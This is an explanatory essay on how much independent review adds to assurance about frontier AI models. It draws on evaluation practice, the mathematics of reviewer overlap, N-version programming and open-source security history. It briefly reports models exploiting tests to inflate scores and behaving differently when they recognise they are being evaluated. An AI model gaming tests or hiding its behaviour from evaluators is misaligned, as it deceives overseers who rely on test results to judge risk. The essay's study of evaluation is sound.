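# How much independent review adds to assurance for frontier AI models

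## What is assurance about an AI model, and what can a developer's own testing not supply?

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text, and often images or sound, and produces a response. The response depends on the model's weights, many billions of numbers produced by training rather than written by hand. During training, the model predicts the next piece of a text, and an automatic procedure compares the prediction with the real continuation and adjusts the weights slightly, repeating this across an enormous body of material. Later rounds of training shape how the model handles requests. Its developers therefore know how they produced the model but not, in any detail, what it will do, and they find that out mostly by running it.

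Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and a handful of companies build them. Anyone can download, run and alter an open-weight model, because its developer has published the weights. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, and everyone else uses the model through an app or a programming interface. Outsiders with black-box access to a model can only send it inputs and read its outputs. Those with white-box access can also inspect and change its weights and internal computations. Various arrangements lie in between, and some outsiders work inside a developer as embedded evaluators, with access to internal models, data or staff.

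### How a developer tests a model

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, what it tends to do, or how well its safeguards hold. The AI Security Institute, the UK government's testing body, describes the main types in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, and developers use them too. The cheapest is an automated question set on a subject such as virology, with another model grading the answers against a rubric written by experts. Agent tests give the model tools and a multi-step task, often a "capture the flag" exercise in which it has to find an item hidden in a target computer system. In red teaming, experts try to get harmful help from the model or get round its refusals. Uplift studies compare people who have the model's help with people who have only existing tools such as internet search. Question sets take days, while full red teaming can take several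 weeks, but the institute warns against drawing strong conclusions from the automated scores alone.

Frontier developers typically arrange such tests in two stages, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from the industry body these companies belong to. Internal teams first assess whether the model crosses a capability threshold, such as giving substantial help to someone making a biological weapon. If it does, they add safeguards, test whether the safeguards work, and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

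The public sees assurance mainly through two kinds of document, system cards and risk reports. A system card accompanies a model's release and describes the model's properties and risks, with test scores and often a summary of outside tests. A risk report is a developer's argument, with evidence, about how much risk its models pose. Such an argument needs a definite claim (the Forum's example is "this model cannot meaningfully assist with biological weapons development"), the results that support it, the assumptions behind it and the conditions under which it holds. Engineers in other safety-critical industries call this kind of structured argument a safety case.

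A single score in a system card depends on many decisions that the score doesn't show. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) emphasises the "harness", meaning the prompts, tools, memory and control code that surround a model during a test. The budget also matters. In one of the AI Security Institute's tests of hacking ability, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the small units of text that a model processes) improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the upper limit. A tester who stopped at 10 million would have unknowingly reported a less dangerous model. Scores can also mislead because the model found a shortcut in the scoring, refused the task or saw the answers during training. A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently as a result, which is known as evaluation awareness.

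### A claim, its evidence and someone who relies on it

NIST, the US standards agency, defines assurance as "grounds for justified confidence" that a claim about security or privacy has been or will be met. APESB's *Extract of Standard on Assurance Engagements ASAE 3000* (2014), an Australian accounting text, describes a practitioner who gathers evidence to raise the confidence of users "other than the responsible party". Applied together to AI, these definitions make assurance justified confidence that a claim about a model or its developer is true, held by someone other than the person making the claim.

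Assurance always involves a claim, some evidence and a person who relies on it, and it can fail at any of these points. The claim "this model is safe", for example, is too broad for anyone to establish at present. The AI Security Institute thinks the science is too young for evaluations to certify a system as safe. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside audits of AI companies, gives a more realistic example, in which auditors with three weeks and access through a programming interface report that they found no evidence of reliable help with novel cyberattacks. This claim is narrow, and its meaning depends partly on how much time and access the auditors had.

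Assurance depends just as much on who is being assured. An engineer who ran the tests and read the logs may have excellent grounds for believing a result, but an insurer reading the system card has to trust the company's report because the insurer can't weigh the underlying evidence.

Definitions of assurance vary. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* says that AI developers can carry out assurance, but gives outside providers a particularly important role in independent verification. Under the narrower definition, a developer's testing supplies evidence, and whether it gives anyone else assurance depends on their reasons for trusting the developer.

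An independent reviewer is a person or body outside the developer that tests a model, or checks the developer's evidence, and forms its own conclusions. *FLARE-AI* (2026) describes a spectrum from in-house evaluation, through contracted evaluation, to fully independent work. Companies tend to call anyone not on their staff a "third party", including organisations that test unreleased models under contract to them.

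### Finding flaws and giving reasons to believe

Outside review can help in two ways. It can improve detection by finding something the developer missed, and it can add credibility by giving the public a reason to believe a claim from an interested party.

Suppose a company says its model refuses to help anyone make a nerve agent. A chemist working under a confidentiality agreement finds that the model does help when a request uses an unusual notation for the compounds. The company fixes the problem and nobody outside hears of it. The model is safer, but the public has no more reason to believe the company. Suppose instead that a university team repeats the company's tests, gets the same results and publishes them. The model is unchanged, but the public no longer has to rely on the company's word alone.

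The credibility of a review depends on the reviewer's ability to detect flaws, because a clean result is evidence only if the reviewer would probably have noticed a flaw had there been one. Finding flaws does not require credibility, since a tester whom the public has never heard of, or has good reason to distrust, can still find one.

An audit can also lead people to believe a developer's claims without giving them good reason to. Brundage and colleagues cite polling in which Americans favour independent expert evaluation over self-assessment, and research across several industries in which audits made organisations' statements seem more credible. Whether people are right to find them more credible depends on what the auditor did.

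OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) gives two kinds of reasons for inviting outside testers. Protection against blind spots and "self-confirmation" concerns detection, while validating safety claims, increasing transparency and fostering trust concern credibility. A company gets some commercial benefit from trust whether or not the testers find anything, which is a good reason for everyone else to ask about detection and credibility separately.

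### Where self-testing falls short, and where it is strong

When a developer tests its own model, it chooses the questions, the methods and how much to publish. Brundage and colleagues give two causes for the weakness of internal evaluation, the first of which would exist even if everyone at the company had good intentions. People test for the failures they can imagine, and a team that works closely together tends to imagine the same ones. Its members may also keep their doubts to themselves. Adding staff with the same training and the same view of the risks will not necessarily help, because they can have a shared blind spot, a flaw that several reviewers miss for the same reason.

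The other cause is a conflict of interest, because the company that wants to release a model quickly also decides whether release is too risky. The authors describe pressure on safety teams to narrow the scope of their work or to sign off early. Some of these authors work for organisations that assess AI models, including METR and Apollo Research, and would gain from more auditing. But the conflict of interest follows from who makes the decision, so the point does not rest on their authority.

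*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) compared 186 reports that developers issued with their models against 248 later sources, most of them by outsiders. Each was scored from 0 to 3 for the detail it gave on seven subjects, including bias, privacy and environmental cost. Developers' reports averaged 0.77 and third-party evaluations 2.64. Part of that gap probably comes from the method. The researchers searched for outside papers subject by subject, so a paper on bias was almost certain to contain a test of bias, whereas a company report scored zero on every subject it skipped. The scores also measure how detailed the reporting was, not how good the tests were. The study covered only social impacts, leaving out biosecurity and the other catastrophic risks that frontier safety testing concentrates on.

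The decline in reporting over time is harder to explain away, because the researchers compare companies with their own earlier reports. Meta reported on bias in some detail for its early models but only vaguely for its most recent one. Reporting on environmental costs dropped significantly after the third quarter of 2023, although the industry had already shown it could report them. One of the ten developer representatives the researchers interviewed gave a reason: "companies don't want to make themselves look bad, so they just don't report anything." Another said that companies often run evaluations only when they help sell the product, affect business metrics or answer a legal demand.

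But the developer has advantages that outside reviewers mostly cannot match. It has the weights, the training records, earlier versions of the model and the people who made it. It can test for months, while outside reviewers working before a release face tight deadlines. Reuel and colleagues point out that only developers can report with authority on where the training data came from, what the model cost and who did the data and moderation work.

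A developer's money and other resources matter as well. Before releasing gpt-oss, an open-weight model, OpenAI tested whether a malicious actor could make it highly capable in biology or hacking by retraining it that way itself. OpenAI judged that outsiders could not usefully run the experiment themselves, which is plausible given the scale of the work, since few organisations outside the big laboratories have the infrastructure or skill. It instead asked outsiders to review the method and results over several weeks. OpenAI adopted some of their recommended changes in the final procedure and published its reasons for declining others. The experiment needed the developer's resources, but it also benefited from a fresh review that the developer could not provide itself.

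Brundage and colleagues describe a general mismatch in which company statements may draw on inside access but lack credibility, while outsiders may be free of conflicts of interest but often lack the access they need. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes in its survey of earlier research that developers decide who gets access to their models and in what form.

### Three jobs for outside assessors

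The Frontier Model Forum sorts outside assessment into three functions: confirmation, robustness and supplementation. The list comes from the companies being assessed, but it is useful, partly because the functions differ in how much detection and credibility they can provide.

Confirmation means checking the developer's own work. Assessors may rerun its tests, review its methods, or follow its reasoning from the results to the conclusion that a model is acceptable to release. The gpt-oss review was of this type. In another example, from the Forum, experts check whether a set of laboratory questions captures the hard steps in making a biological weapon or only tests general microbiology. Confirmation bears directly on credibility because it concerns the claim the company is making. The Forum also reports that rerunning tests often reveals subtle mistakes in how the developer carried them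 out. A review on paper will miss those mistakes. Confirmation also stays within the developer's framework, so it is a poor way to discover a danger that the developer never thought to ask about.

Robustness reviews, in which outsiders use their own methods or attack the safeguards as a criminal might, are probably better for that. METR, for example, uses its own collection of tasks to estimate a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that the model can complete at a given level of reliability. Its first estimate for GPT-5.4 was about 13 hours. Human review then showed that some of the model's successes came from exploiting the test rather than doing the task, and excluding them lowered the estimate to about 6 hours. The correction made the model look less capable, so independent methods do not always produce more worrying results, and they need checking like anyone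 else's. A conclusion is stronger when different methods lead to it. The Forum cautions that the quality of outside methods varies and that few people have both testing skill and deep knowledge of a field.

In supplementation, the developer brings in expertise it lacks. For ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, OpenAI gave biology experts a version of the model that answers any request, harmful or not, and had them try scenarios they devised themselves. The experts scored how much the model would help someone like themselves and how much it would help a novice. They may well notice things that AI researchers would not. But their scores go into the developer's assessment, and the developer draws the conclusion, so supplementation adds more to detection than to credibility.

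The Forum would fit the mix to the model. Some targeted confirmation may be enough for a model far below the danger thresholds, while a model near or above them might also benefit from robustness testing. The developer initially determines how near a model is to a threshold through its own capability assessment.

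## How much should each additional reviewer be expected to find?

Suppose a model has a flaw that any one reviewer has a 30% chance of finding. A second reviewer who works separately also has a 30% chance, but only makes a difference in the 70% of cases where the first one missed it. Both miss it with probability 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%, so two reviewers catch the flaw 51% of the time. If each reviewer finds a flaw with probability p, independently of the others, then n reviewers find it with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. At p = 0.3, this gives 30% for one reviewer, 66% for three, 83% for five and 97% for ten. The tenth reviewer adds about one percentage point, compared with 30 for the first.

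If a model has many flaws with the same p, the formula also gives the share the group should expect to find. It assumes that every flaw is equally easy to find, and that one reviewer missing a flaw doesn't change the chance that the next will miss it. Both assumptions are usually false, and each usually makes a group of reviewers look more thorough than it is.

### Where the formula has worked

People who test software interfaces for confusing features have used this formula for decades. Nielsen and Landauer (1993), in *A Mathematical Model of the Finding of Usability Problems*, fitted it to 11 studies, five of users trying a system and six of evaluators inspecting one. The formula mostly fit very well, and p averaged 0.31. At that rate, five people find about 84% of the problems, which is the origin of a popular rule that five test users are enough.

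Results vary a lot around the average, though. For a large office package, the fitted p was only 0.12, so five users would find fewer than half of its problems. *How Many Users Does it Take to Change a Web Site?* (SIGCHI Bulletin, 2001) mentions a website study in which 18 users found fewer than half of the predicted problems.

The value of p also depends on the reviewer's expertise. *Finding Usability Problems Through Heuristic Evaluation* (Nielsen, 1992) reported that usability specialists found more problems than non-specialists, and that "double experts", who also knew the kind of interface under review, found more still. For one telephone banking system, Nielsen and Landauer's fitted values of p were 0.21 for non-specialists, 0.38 for specialists and 0.58 for double experts. The non-specialists' curve levelled off at about 12 problems, although the system had at least 16, while the double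 experts' curve predicts that two of them would find about 13. Extrapolating a fitted curve is risky, but these two curves suggest that no number of non-specialists would have matched two double experts.

The number of reviewers worth paying for depends on how much harm a missed flaw could do. For a medium-to-large software project, Nielsen and Landauer assumed that each extra evaluator costs $600 and that each problem found is worth $15,000. The benefit per dollar was highest at about four evaluators, but each additional evaluator up to the sixteenth still brought in more than they cost. For a flaw that could help someone make a weapon, it may be worth hiring reviewers who will probably find nothing.

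### When some flaws are much harder to find

Suppose half of a model's flaws are easy to find, with p = 0.5, and half are hard, with p = 0.02. The average p is 0.26. Someone who puts that average into the formula will greatly overestimate how many flaws a large group of reviewers will find.

| Reviewers | Predicted from the average p of 0.26 | Actually expected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 26% |
| 3 | 59% | 47% |
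| 5 | 78% | 53% |
| 10 | 95% | 59% |

The first few reviewers find nearly all of the easy flaws. Each later reviewer mostly finds the same ones again and has a 2% chance of finding any particular hard one. Finding 95% of all the flaws would take about 114 reviewers. Software companies sometimes attract that many by offering cash rewards for bugs, but few organisations could give that many people meaningful access to an unreleased model.

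The flaws left for outside reviewers of frontier models may be especially hard to find, because the developer has usually tested the model first and fixed what it found. If so, a reviewer's record on untested systems, which still have many easy-to-find flaws, will be a poor guide to how many of the remaining flaws they will find.

### Estimating how many flaws remain

The overlap between reviewers' lists of flaws gives some indication of how many flaws a model has. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by marking and releasing the animals they catch, then counting how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. This method, called capture-recapture, also works for estimating the number of flaws in a model.

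Suppose one reviewer finds 12 flaws, another finds 10, and 6 are on both lists. The second reviewer found half of the flaws the first one found. If the second reviewer's 10 flaws are also half of all the flaws, the total is about 20. Together the reviewers have found 16, so about four remain. Nielsen and Landauer give a version of this calculation for two evaluators, based on how many problems one person finds on average and how many a pair finds together. It also gives about 20 with these numbers.

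The estimate is too low when some flaws are hard for every reviewer to find. If a model has 50 easy flaws and 50 hard ones, with the same detection rates as before, two reviewers would find about 26 each, with 12 or 13 in common, nearly all of them easy. The calculation then gives a total of about 54, which implies that about 14 flaws are left to find, when the real number is about 60. The reviewers' lists overlap heavily because both find many of the easy flaws, and in this calculation a heavy overlap implies that they have found most of the flaws.

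More reviewers make the estimate steadier. With four people, the standard deviation of the estimates in Nielsen and Landauer's data was 21% of the number of problems observed, and with six it was 9%. But a steady estimate can still be too low, and theirs tended to be slightly low overall. A long list of flaws that only one person found is a warning sign. In the office package, 15 users found 145 problems, 76 of which were found by only one user, and the fitted model estimated a total of 166.

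Reviewers who use different methods can push the estimate the other way. If one reviewer is good at finding the flaws that the other tends to miss, their lists will overlap little and the calculation will give too high a total. So the overlap is hard to interpret without knowing how each reviewer worked.

### Why separate people miss the same things

Reviewers can share a blind spot even if they never talk to each other or copy each other's work. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why by studying programs instead of reviewers. They imagined a large population of programmers separately writing the same program, and defined an input's difficulty as the share of those programs that would fail on it. They proved that the chance of two programs failing together is the square of the average failure rate plus the variance in difficulty,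 so the programs fail independently only if every input is equally difficult.

The same mathematics applies to reviewers. In the example above, a reviewer misses 50% of the easy flaws and 98% of the hard ones, or 74% on average. If the misses were independent, two reviewers would both miss a given flaw 55% of the time (0.74 squared). The true figure is 61%, and the difference is the variance in the miss rate across flaws. If one reviewer misses a flaw, the chance that the next will miss it rises from 74% to 82%, because the flaw is probably hard.

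The classic experiment on this question tested N-version programming, a way of building reliable software. Several teams each write a program from the same specification, the programs run side by side, and the system accepts the majority's answer. This should work very well if the programs fail independently, because two would rarely be wrong on the same input. By the mid-1980s, engineers were using paired programs in the wing-flap controls of the Airbus A310 and in Swedish railway signalling.

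For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two American universities each write a program that decides, from radar readings, whether to launch an interceptor missile. They told the students not to discuss the work. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before it counted as finished. The tests were different for each program, because a common set might have weeded out the faults that the programs shared. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on one million random inputs and compared the results with those of a trusted reference program.

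Six of the 27 programs never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. If failures had been independent, there would have been about 127 such inputs, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a blog post that revisits the data. Eight programs failed at once on two inputs.

About half of the faults involved more than one program. In one case, the program had to decide whether three points lie on a straight line, which they do if the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one student forgot about 180. Shared teaching doesn't explain the overlap, because in Knight and Leveson's preliminary analysis every shared fault appeared at both universities. The program by the most experienced real-time programmer in the group also shared several faults with the others.

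Knight and Leveson were cautious about generalizing their result, since they had tested one fairly small problem and most of the programmers had little work experience. They concluded only that N-version programming may be less reliable than a calculation that assumes independence would suggest, not that it is useless. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, they described independence as one aspect of the method. They also offered two explanations for the shared faults that are relevant to reviewers. Some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone, or ordinary testing may catch the unusual mistakes and leave the common ones.

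Programs written by AI also tend to fail together. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the same missile specification to AI coding agents from several companies and got 48 programs that passed the initial tests. Two or more programs failed on 429 of a million inputs, against about 115 expected if their failures were independent. A common mistake was to compute the circle that passes through three points when the specification called for the smallest circle that contains them. More than half of the pairs of faulty programs made with different agents failed on exactly the same inputs.

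Majority voting among three programs still reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. However, one very bad program accounted for more than half of all the individual failures, and any two sound programs can outvote it. Voting is much less useful against a mistake that most of the voters make.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve language models on 224 programming problems. Voting among five programs gave 44% of the improvement expected if their failures were independent, and less than 30% when all five came from the same model. Changing the instructions to a model made almost no difference. The programs' failures also overlapped more on edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum permitted size. A group of current models might do better, because many of the models tested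 were small or dated, and the stronger ones shared fewer failures with the rest. But the stronger models still tended to repeat their own mistakes. A review team that runs one AI model five times with different prompts should not count the results as five independent reviews.

Writing a program is a different job from reviewing one, and review tolerates more individual errors than a majority vote does. If one of five reviewers finds a flaw and can demonstrate it, that is enough even if the other four missed it, so the concern is flaws that all five miss.

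### What a second clean result is worth

Shared blind spots matter for credibility as well as detection, because a review that finds nothing is also evidence for the public. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model has a serious flaw, and a test catches such a flaw 70% of the time and never raises a false alarm. Of 1,000 such models, 200 would have the flaw. The test would catch 140 of those and pass the other 60, along with the 800 sound models. Since 60 of the 860 models that pass would have the flaw, one clean result reduces the risk from 20% to 7.0%.

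If a second test is independent of the first and just as good, it catches 42 of the 60 that the first test missed and misses 18. The risk after two clean results is 18 in 818, or 2.2%.

Now suppose the second test resembles the first and misses 80% of the flawed models that the first one missed. It catches only 12 of the 60, leaving 48 flawed models among 848, or 5.7%. The public learns very little from this result, even if the second reviewer is honest, skilled and entirely free of the developer's influence. It would take six such tests, each catching a fifth of the remaining flawed models, to do better than the single independent test.

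Someone who knows only that two reviewers found no problems can't tell the 2.2% case from the 5.7% case. They also need to know how the reviewers' tests worked and what both sets of tests might miss. Evaluation awareness, for example, could make many tests that look quite different miss the same flaw.

### Why a different method can be worth more

A developer or regulator can reduce shared blind spots by choosing reviewers who work differently. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) extended Eckhardt and Lee's theory to programs developed by different methods. A case that is hard with one method may be easy with another. If the hard cases differ enough, two programs can in theory fail together even less often than they would if their failures were independent.

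*Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (Littlewood, Popov and colleagues, 2000) applies this idea to finding faults. Using the same method twice never does better than independence would predict, and it does worse whenever some faults are harder than others for that method to find. Using two different methods does better than independence would predict if the faults that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other.

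They illustrated this with an experiment on railway signalling software. Researchers planted eight faults in each of two programs and trained computer science students either to read the code or to test how the program behaved. The results covered 27 code checkers and 36 testers. Some faults were much easier for one group to find than for the other. In one case, 15% of checkers and 94% of testers missed the fault. In another, 81% of checkers and 28% of testers missed it.

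From these rates, the researchers calculated what pairs of reviewers would leave behind across the two programs:

| Review | Faults left undetected |
|---|---|
| One round of checking | 42.6% |
| One round of testing | 48.3% |
| Two rounds of testing | 30.6% |
| Two rounds of checking | 24.4% |
| One round of each | 18.9% |

A tester was a better second reviewer than another checker, even though checkers had higher individual scores on average, because the first checker had already found many of the faults that checkers find easily. Together, a checker and a tester missed slightly fewer faults than the 20.6% expected if their misses were independent. The evidence is modest, since the reviewers were students and there were only 16 faults, and the advantage over independence came from just one of the two programs. In the other program, the two methods missed the same faults slightly more often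 than independence would imply, but combining them was still better than repeating either one.

A different method still has to be reasonably good. If the second reviewer had only a 10% chance of catching any given fault, the pair would miss about 38% of faults, which is much worse than two rounds of checking. Littlewood and colleagues therefore give their clearest advice for methods of similar strength, showing that it is best to spread effort across them as evenly as possible. For an AI developer that has already run a large set of biology questions, a skilled biologist who tries her own scenarios could easily be worth more than another team with a similar set of questions.

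The railway researchers could measure all this because they had planted the faults and knew what each person had missed. Reviewers of a real model don't have a list of its flaws. They could plant known flaws in a test copy and see which methods find them, but they would learn only about the kinds of flaw they thought to plant.

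## Did opening source code to many readers make software more secure?

Programmers write software as source code, text that other programmers can read. A company that sells closed software usually keeps its source code private and ships only a version that computers can run. An open-source project publishes its source code, so anyone can read it, report flaws and suggest changes. A popular open-source program therefore has thousands of potential reviewers, far more than any AI developer could invite to test an unreleased model.

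Eric Raymond, a programmer who studied the early growth of Linux, made the best-known argument that opening source code to many readers makes software better. In *Release Early, Release Often*, a chapter of *The Cathedral and the Bazaar*, he wrote "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow" and called this Linus's Law, after Linus Torvalds, who started Linux as an operating system kernel in 1991.

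In his longer, more careful version, a project with enough people testing early releases and helping with the code will quickly pin down almost every problem, and the fix will be obvious to someone. The person who finds a problem doesn't have to be the one who solves it, and Torvalds thought finding it was the harder part.

Much of Raymond's "many eyeballs" argument is about running software rather than reading its code. More users put a program under more kinds of stress. They also bring different tools and ways of thinking, so a given bug is more likely to be easy for one of them. This is close to Littlewood and colleagues' reason for combining different methods of review. Raymond adds that contributors select themselves, and that anyone who has learned the code well enough to submit a reasonable fix probably has something useful to offer.

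The law is hard to test because Raymond doesn't say how many eyeballs are enough. If a bug survives for years, a defender of the law can always reply that too few people were looking. Raymond's evidence was that Linux worked. He argued that if the law were false, undiscovered deep bugs should have brought Linux down, because so many people were changing it.

That is reasonable evidence about bugs that crash computers, but much weaker evidence about security vulnerabilities, the flaws that an attacker can exploit. Vulnerabilities often have no effect on ordinary use, so millions of people can run a program for years without noticing one.

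### Heartbleed

OpenSSL is a free software library that websites and other online services use to encrypt their traffic. Its "heartbeat" feature lets one computer check that its connection to another still works by sending a short message, stating the message's length and asking for the message back. OpenSSL did not check that the stated length was correct. An attacker could send a tiny message, claim that it was about 64,000 bytes long, and receive the message followed by whatever was next to it in the server's memory. That could include passwords or the secret keys that protected the whole site. The attacker could repeat this indefinitely, usually without leaving a trace in the server's logs.

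The flaw, later named Heartbleed, entered OpenSSL's public code at the end of 2011, went out in a release in March 2012 and wasn't fixed until April 2014. Both the programmer who contributed the feature and the OpenSSL developer who reviewed his work missed it. Neel Mehta of Google's security team found it during a line-by-line review of the code. Engineers at Codenomicon, a Finnish security company, found it separately at about the same time while improving a product that tests software from the outside.

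A large part of the web depended on OpenSSL, but only one person worked on it full time. A few others helped part time, and the project typically received about $2,000 a year in donations.

OpenSSL gained funding and developers after Heartbleed. By the end of 2016, the number of code changes per month had tripled, and developers had found and fixed 91 vulnerabilities. Judged by its count of known vulnerabilities, OpenSSL would have seemed to be getting worse just as its maintenance improved.

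This case disproves a popular version of the claim, that wide use guarantees somebody competent has checked the code. One case can't refute the claim itself, which is about "almost every" problem.

### Do files with more developers have fewer vulnerabilities?

If having more people work on code makes it safer, files that many developers have worked on should have fewer vulnerabilities. Meneely and Williams tested this in 2009 on the Linux kernel in Red Hat Enterprise Linux 4. *Investigating the Relationship between Developer Collaboration and Software Security* (Meneely, 2011) gives later figures for the same kernel. In the 16 months before its release, 557 developers changed 10,454 of its files. By February 2010, 284 of those files had needed a fix for a vulnerability discovered after the release.

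Files that nine or more developers had changed were about fifteen times as likely to be vulnerable as the others (44.4% compared with 2.9%), the opposite of what Raymond's law would suggest. However, there were few such files, and they accounted for only 9.5% of the vulnerable ones, or about 27 files.

The pattern held elsewhere. Meneely and Williams (2010), in *Strengthening the empirical analysis of the relationship between Linus' Law and software security*, added the programming language PHP and Wireshark, a program for inspecting network traffic. Meneely's thesis gives these averages for the three projects:

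| Project | Developers per vulnerable file | Developers per other file | Changes per vulnerable file | Changes per other file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linux kernel | 5.0 | 2.2 | 14.2 | 4.0 |
| PHP | 6 | 1 | 18 | 2 |
| Wireshark | 6 | 3 | 13 | 4 |

One explanation is that when many people change the same code, some don't know each other's work and may make changes that are each sensible but dangerous in combination. In all three projects, vulnerable files were also more likely to have been changed by groups of developers who otherwise worked apart, which fits this explanation.

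But the last two columns suggest another explanation. Vulnerable files had at least three times as many changes as the others, and each change is a chance to make a mistake. According to *The Secret Life of Software Vulnerabilities*, at least four changes contribute to a vulnerability on average, and most are made by developers with heavy workloads. A file that does something complicated and important will attract many changes, developers and vulnerabilities, even if having many developers does no harm in itself. The comparison of kernel files did not adjust for their size or complexity.

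Uneven detection could also explain some of the difference. Meneely called the other files "neutral" rather than safe because they might have vulnerabilities that nobody had found. If people also search busy files more, those files will have more known vulnerabilities for that reason alone. Developers who arrived to fix the vulnerabilities did not inflate the developer count, because Meneely counted developers before the release and vulnerabilities after it.

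These studies also provide more evidence about writers than readers, because they count developers who changed even one line of a file but not people who studied the whole file without changing it.

*An empirical investigation of socio-technical code review metrics and security vulnerabilities* (Meneely, Neuberger and colleagues, 2014) came closer to testing Raymond's claim by looking at reviewers. The researchers studied 159,254 code reviews, and 667 vulnerabilities those reviews had missed, in Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, where developers check one another's changes. Files that more developers had reviewed were more likely to be vulnerable, even after the researchers accounted for file size.

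A sensible project asks more people to review its riskiest code, such as the parts that handle data from unknown websites, so the Chromium findings don't mean the project should use fewer reviewers. Similarly, hospital patients who have seen ten doctors are probably sicker than those who have seen one, but that doesn't mean the doctors made them sicker. Adjusting for file size doesn't solve the problem, because two files of the same length can carry very different risks.

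The Chromium researchers' other main result, which is more useful, is that files were less likely to be vulnerable if their reviewers had previously taken part in reviews that fixed vulnerabilities. Selection would probably make this effect look smaller, because security experts look worse when a project sends them its dangerous code. The finding is consistent with Nielsen's results for double experts. The researchers also named unfamiliarity among collaborators as a risk.

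### Who finds the vulnerabilities?

Most people who could look for vulnerabilities in open-source software never report one, and a minority of reporters account for most of the reports. Alexopoulos, Meneely and colleagues (*Who are Vulnerability Reporters?*, 2021) collected the names credited with reporting 4,756 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, PHP, the Apache web server and Mozilla's software, including the Firefox browser. They identified 2,193 reporters, mostly individuals, with some teams and organisations.

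At Mozilla, 22% of reporters made 78% of the vulnerability reports. The figures were 28% and 72% for Linux, 30% and 70% for PHP, and 41% and 59% for Apache. The most productive reporters also tended to specialise. Of the 18 people or groups with more than 20 Linux reports each, 13 concentrated on one broad type of vulnerability. Only 83 reporters found vulnerabilities in more than one of the four projects.

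Occasional reporters still matter. In a typical year, about half of the people who reported vulnerabilities in Linux or Mozilla's software were doing so for the first time. A project that relied only on its regular reporters would lose the newcomers' reports, which may include flaws that specialists tend to overlook. The data can't show whether they do, because they record who reported each flaw but not who else would have found it.

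Alexopoulos and colleagues found that most vulnerability reporters had not otherwise been involved in the projects, and they concluded that popular projects don't automatically attract enough reporters. They quote Jim Zemlin, then head of the Linux Foundation, who said of Heartbleed that "the eyeballs weren't really looking". An important limitation of the study is that people who search and find nothing leave no report, so the number of reporters is a poor measure of how many people are looking.

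Knowing the code may help people find bugs as much as knowing security does. Qu (2026), in a blog post on the Linux kernel, calculates that bugs lasted 0.88 years on average when the programmer who introduced them also fixed them, and 2.59 years when someone else did. Qu credits those programmers' knowledge of how the code should work. But programmers are also likely to notice their own mistakes while they are still working on the same code. The analysis covers bugs of all kinds and has not been peer reviewed, so it is only weak evidence about security.

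### How long do vulnerabilities survive?

Many vulnerabilities survive for a long time in widely used public code, which shouldn't happen if having enough readers makes every bug easy to find. *Security bug lifetime* (Cook, 2016) cites an earlier analysis in which security bugs in the Linux kernel lasted about five years on average before its developers noticed them.

In the fullest early study, *Milk or Wine* (2006), Ozment and Schechter looked at the operating system OpenBSD. They chose it partly because its developers are known for putting security first. If even OpenBSD wasn't running out of vulnerabilities, less careful projects probably weren't either. Starting with the version released in May 1998, they traced every vulnerability reported over the next seven and a half years back to the release that introduced it.

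Of the 140 vulnerabilities, 87 were already in the original version, even though OpenBSD's developers had carried out an extensive security audit before the study began. Half of those 87 took at least 2.6 years to find. The original version accounted for 62% of the vulnerabilities and 61% of the code still in use at the end of the study, so old code was about as vulnerable as newer code.

Reports of these original vulnerabilities fell from 58 in the first half of the study to 28 in the second. Ozment and Schechter tried seven statistical models of the decline, and one fitted acceptably. Under that model, the expected gap between reports had grown from about 20 days to about 42, and people had found 67.6% of the original vulnerabilities, which would leave about 40 still in the code.

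This result was more encouraging than Rescorla's in *Is finding security holes a good idea?* His data could not rule out that people keep finding vulnerabilities in a given piece of software at a constant rate for years, in which case finding and fixing them would do little to reduce the number left. Ozment and Schechter used more accurate dates, and later work supports their result. In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues followed OpenBSD for 22 years and Firefox for nine, and concluded that both had become more secure. They also concluded that today's developers do not necessarily write more secure code than their predecessors, so the improvement may come more from fixing vulnerabilities than from better programming.

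The number of reports may fall, though, because fewer vulnerabilities are left, because the remaining ones are harder to find, or because fewer people are looking. Ozment and Schechter acknowledge that they could not tell how many people had searched OpenBSD, for how long or with what skill.

Changes in effort could be large enough to matter. Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, found that the number of people making security fixes to Mozilla's software rose and fell in proportion to the number of fixes. The counts may mostly reflect how many people were working on security, or Mozilla may have assigned more people whenever more reports came in.

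Vulnerability lifetimes are just as easy to misread. *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* (Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues, 2022) measured them in 11 open-source projects. The average was four years, with about two for Chromium and seven for OpenSSL, according to TU Darmstadt's announcement of the study, *Paper accepted at USENIX Security '22*. These figures cover only vulnerabilities that somebody eventually found, so a project that nobody examines will have no recorded lifetimes, and a thorough audit that removes ten-year-old flaws will raise the average and make the project look worse.

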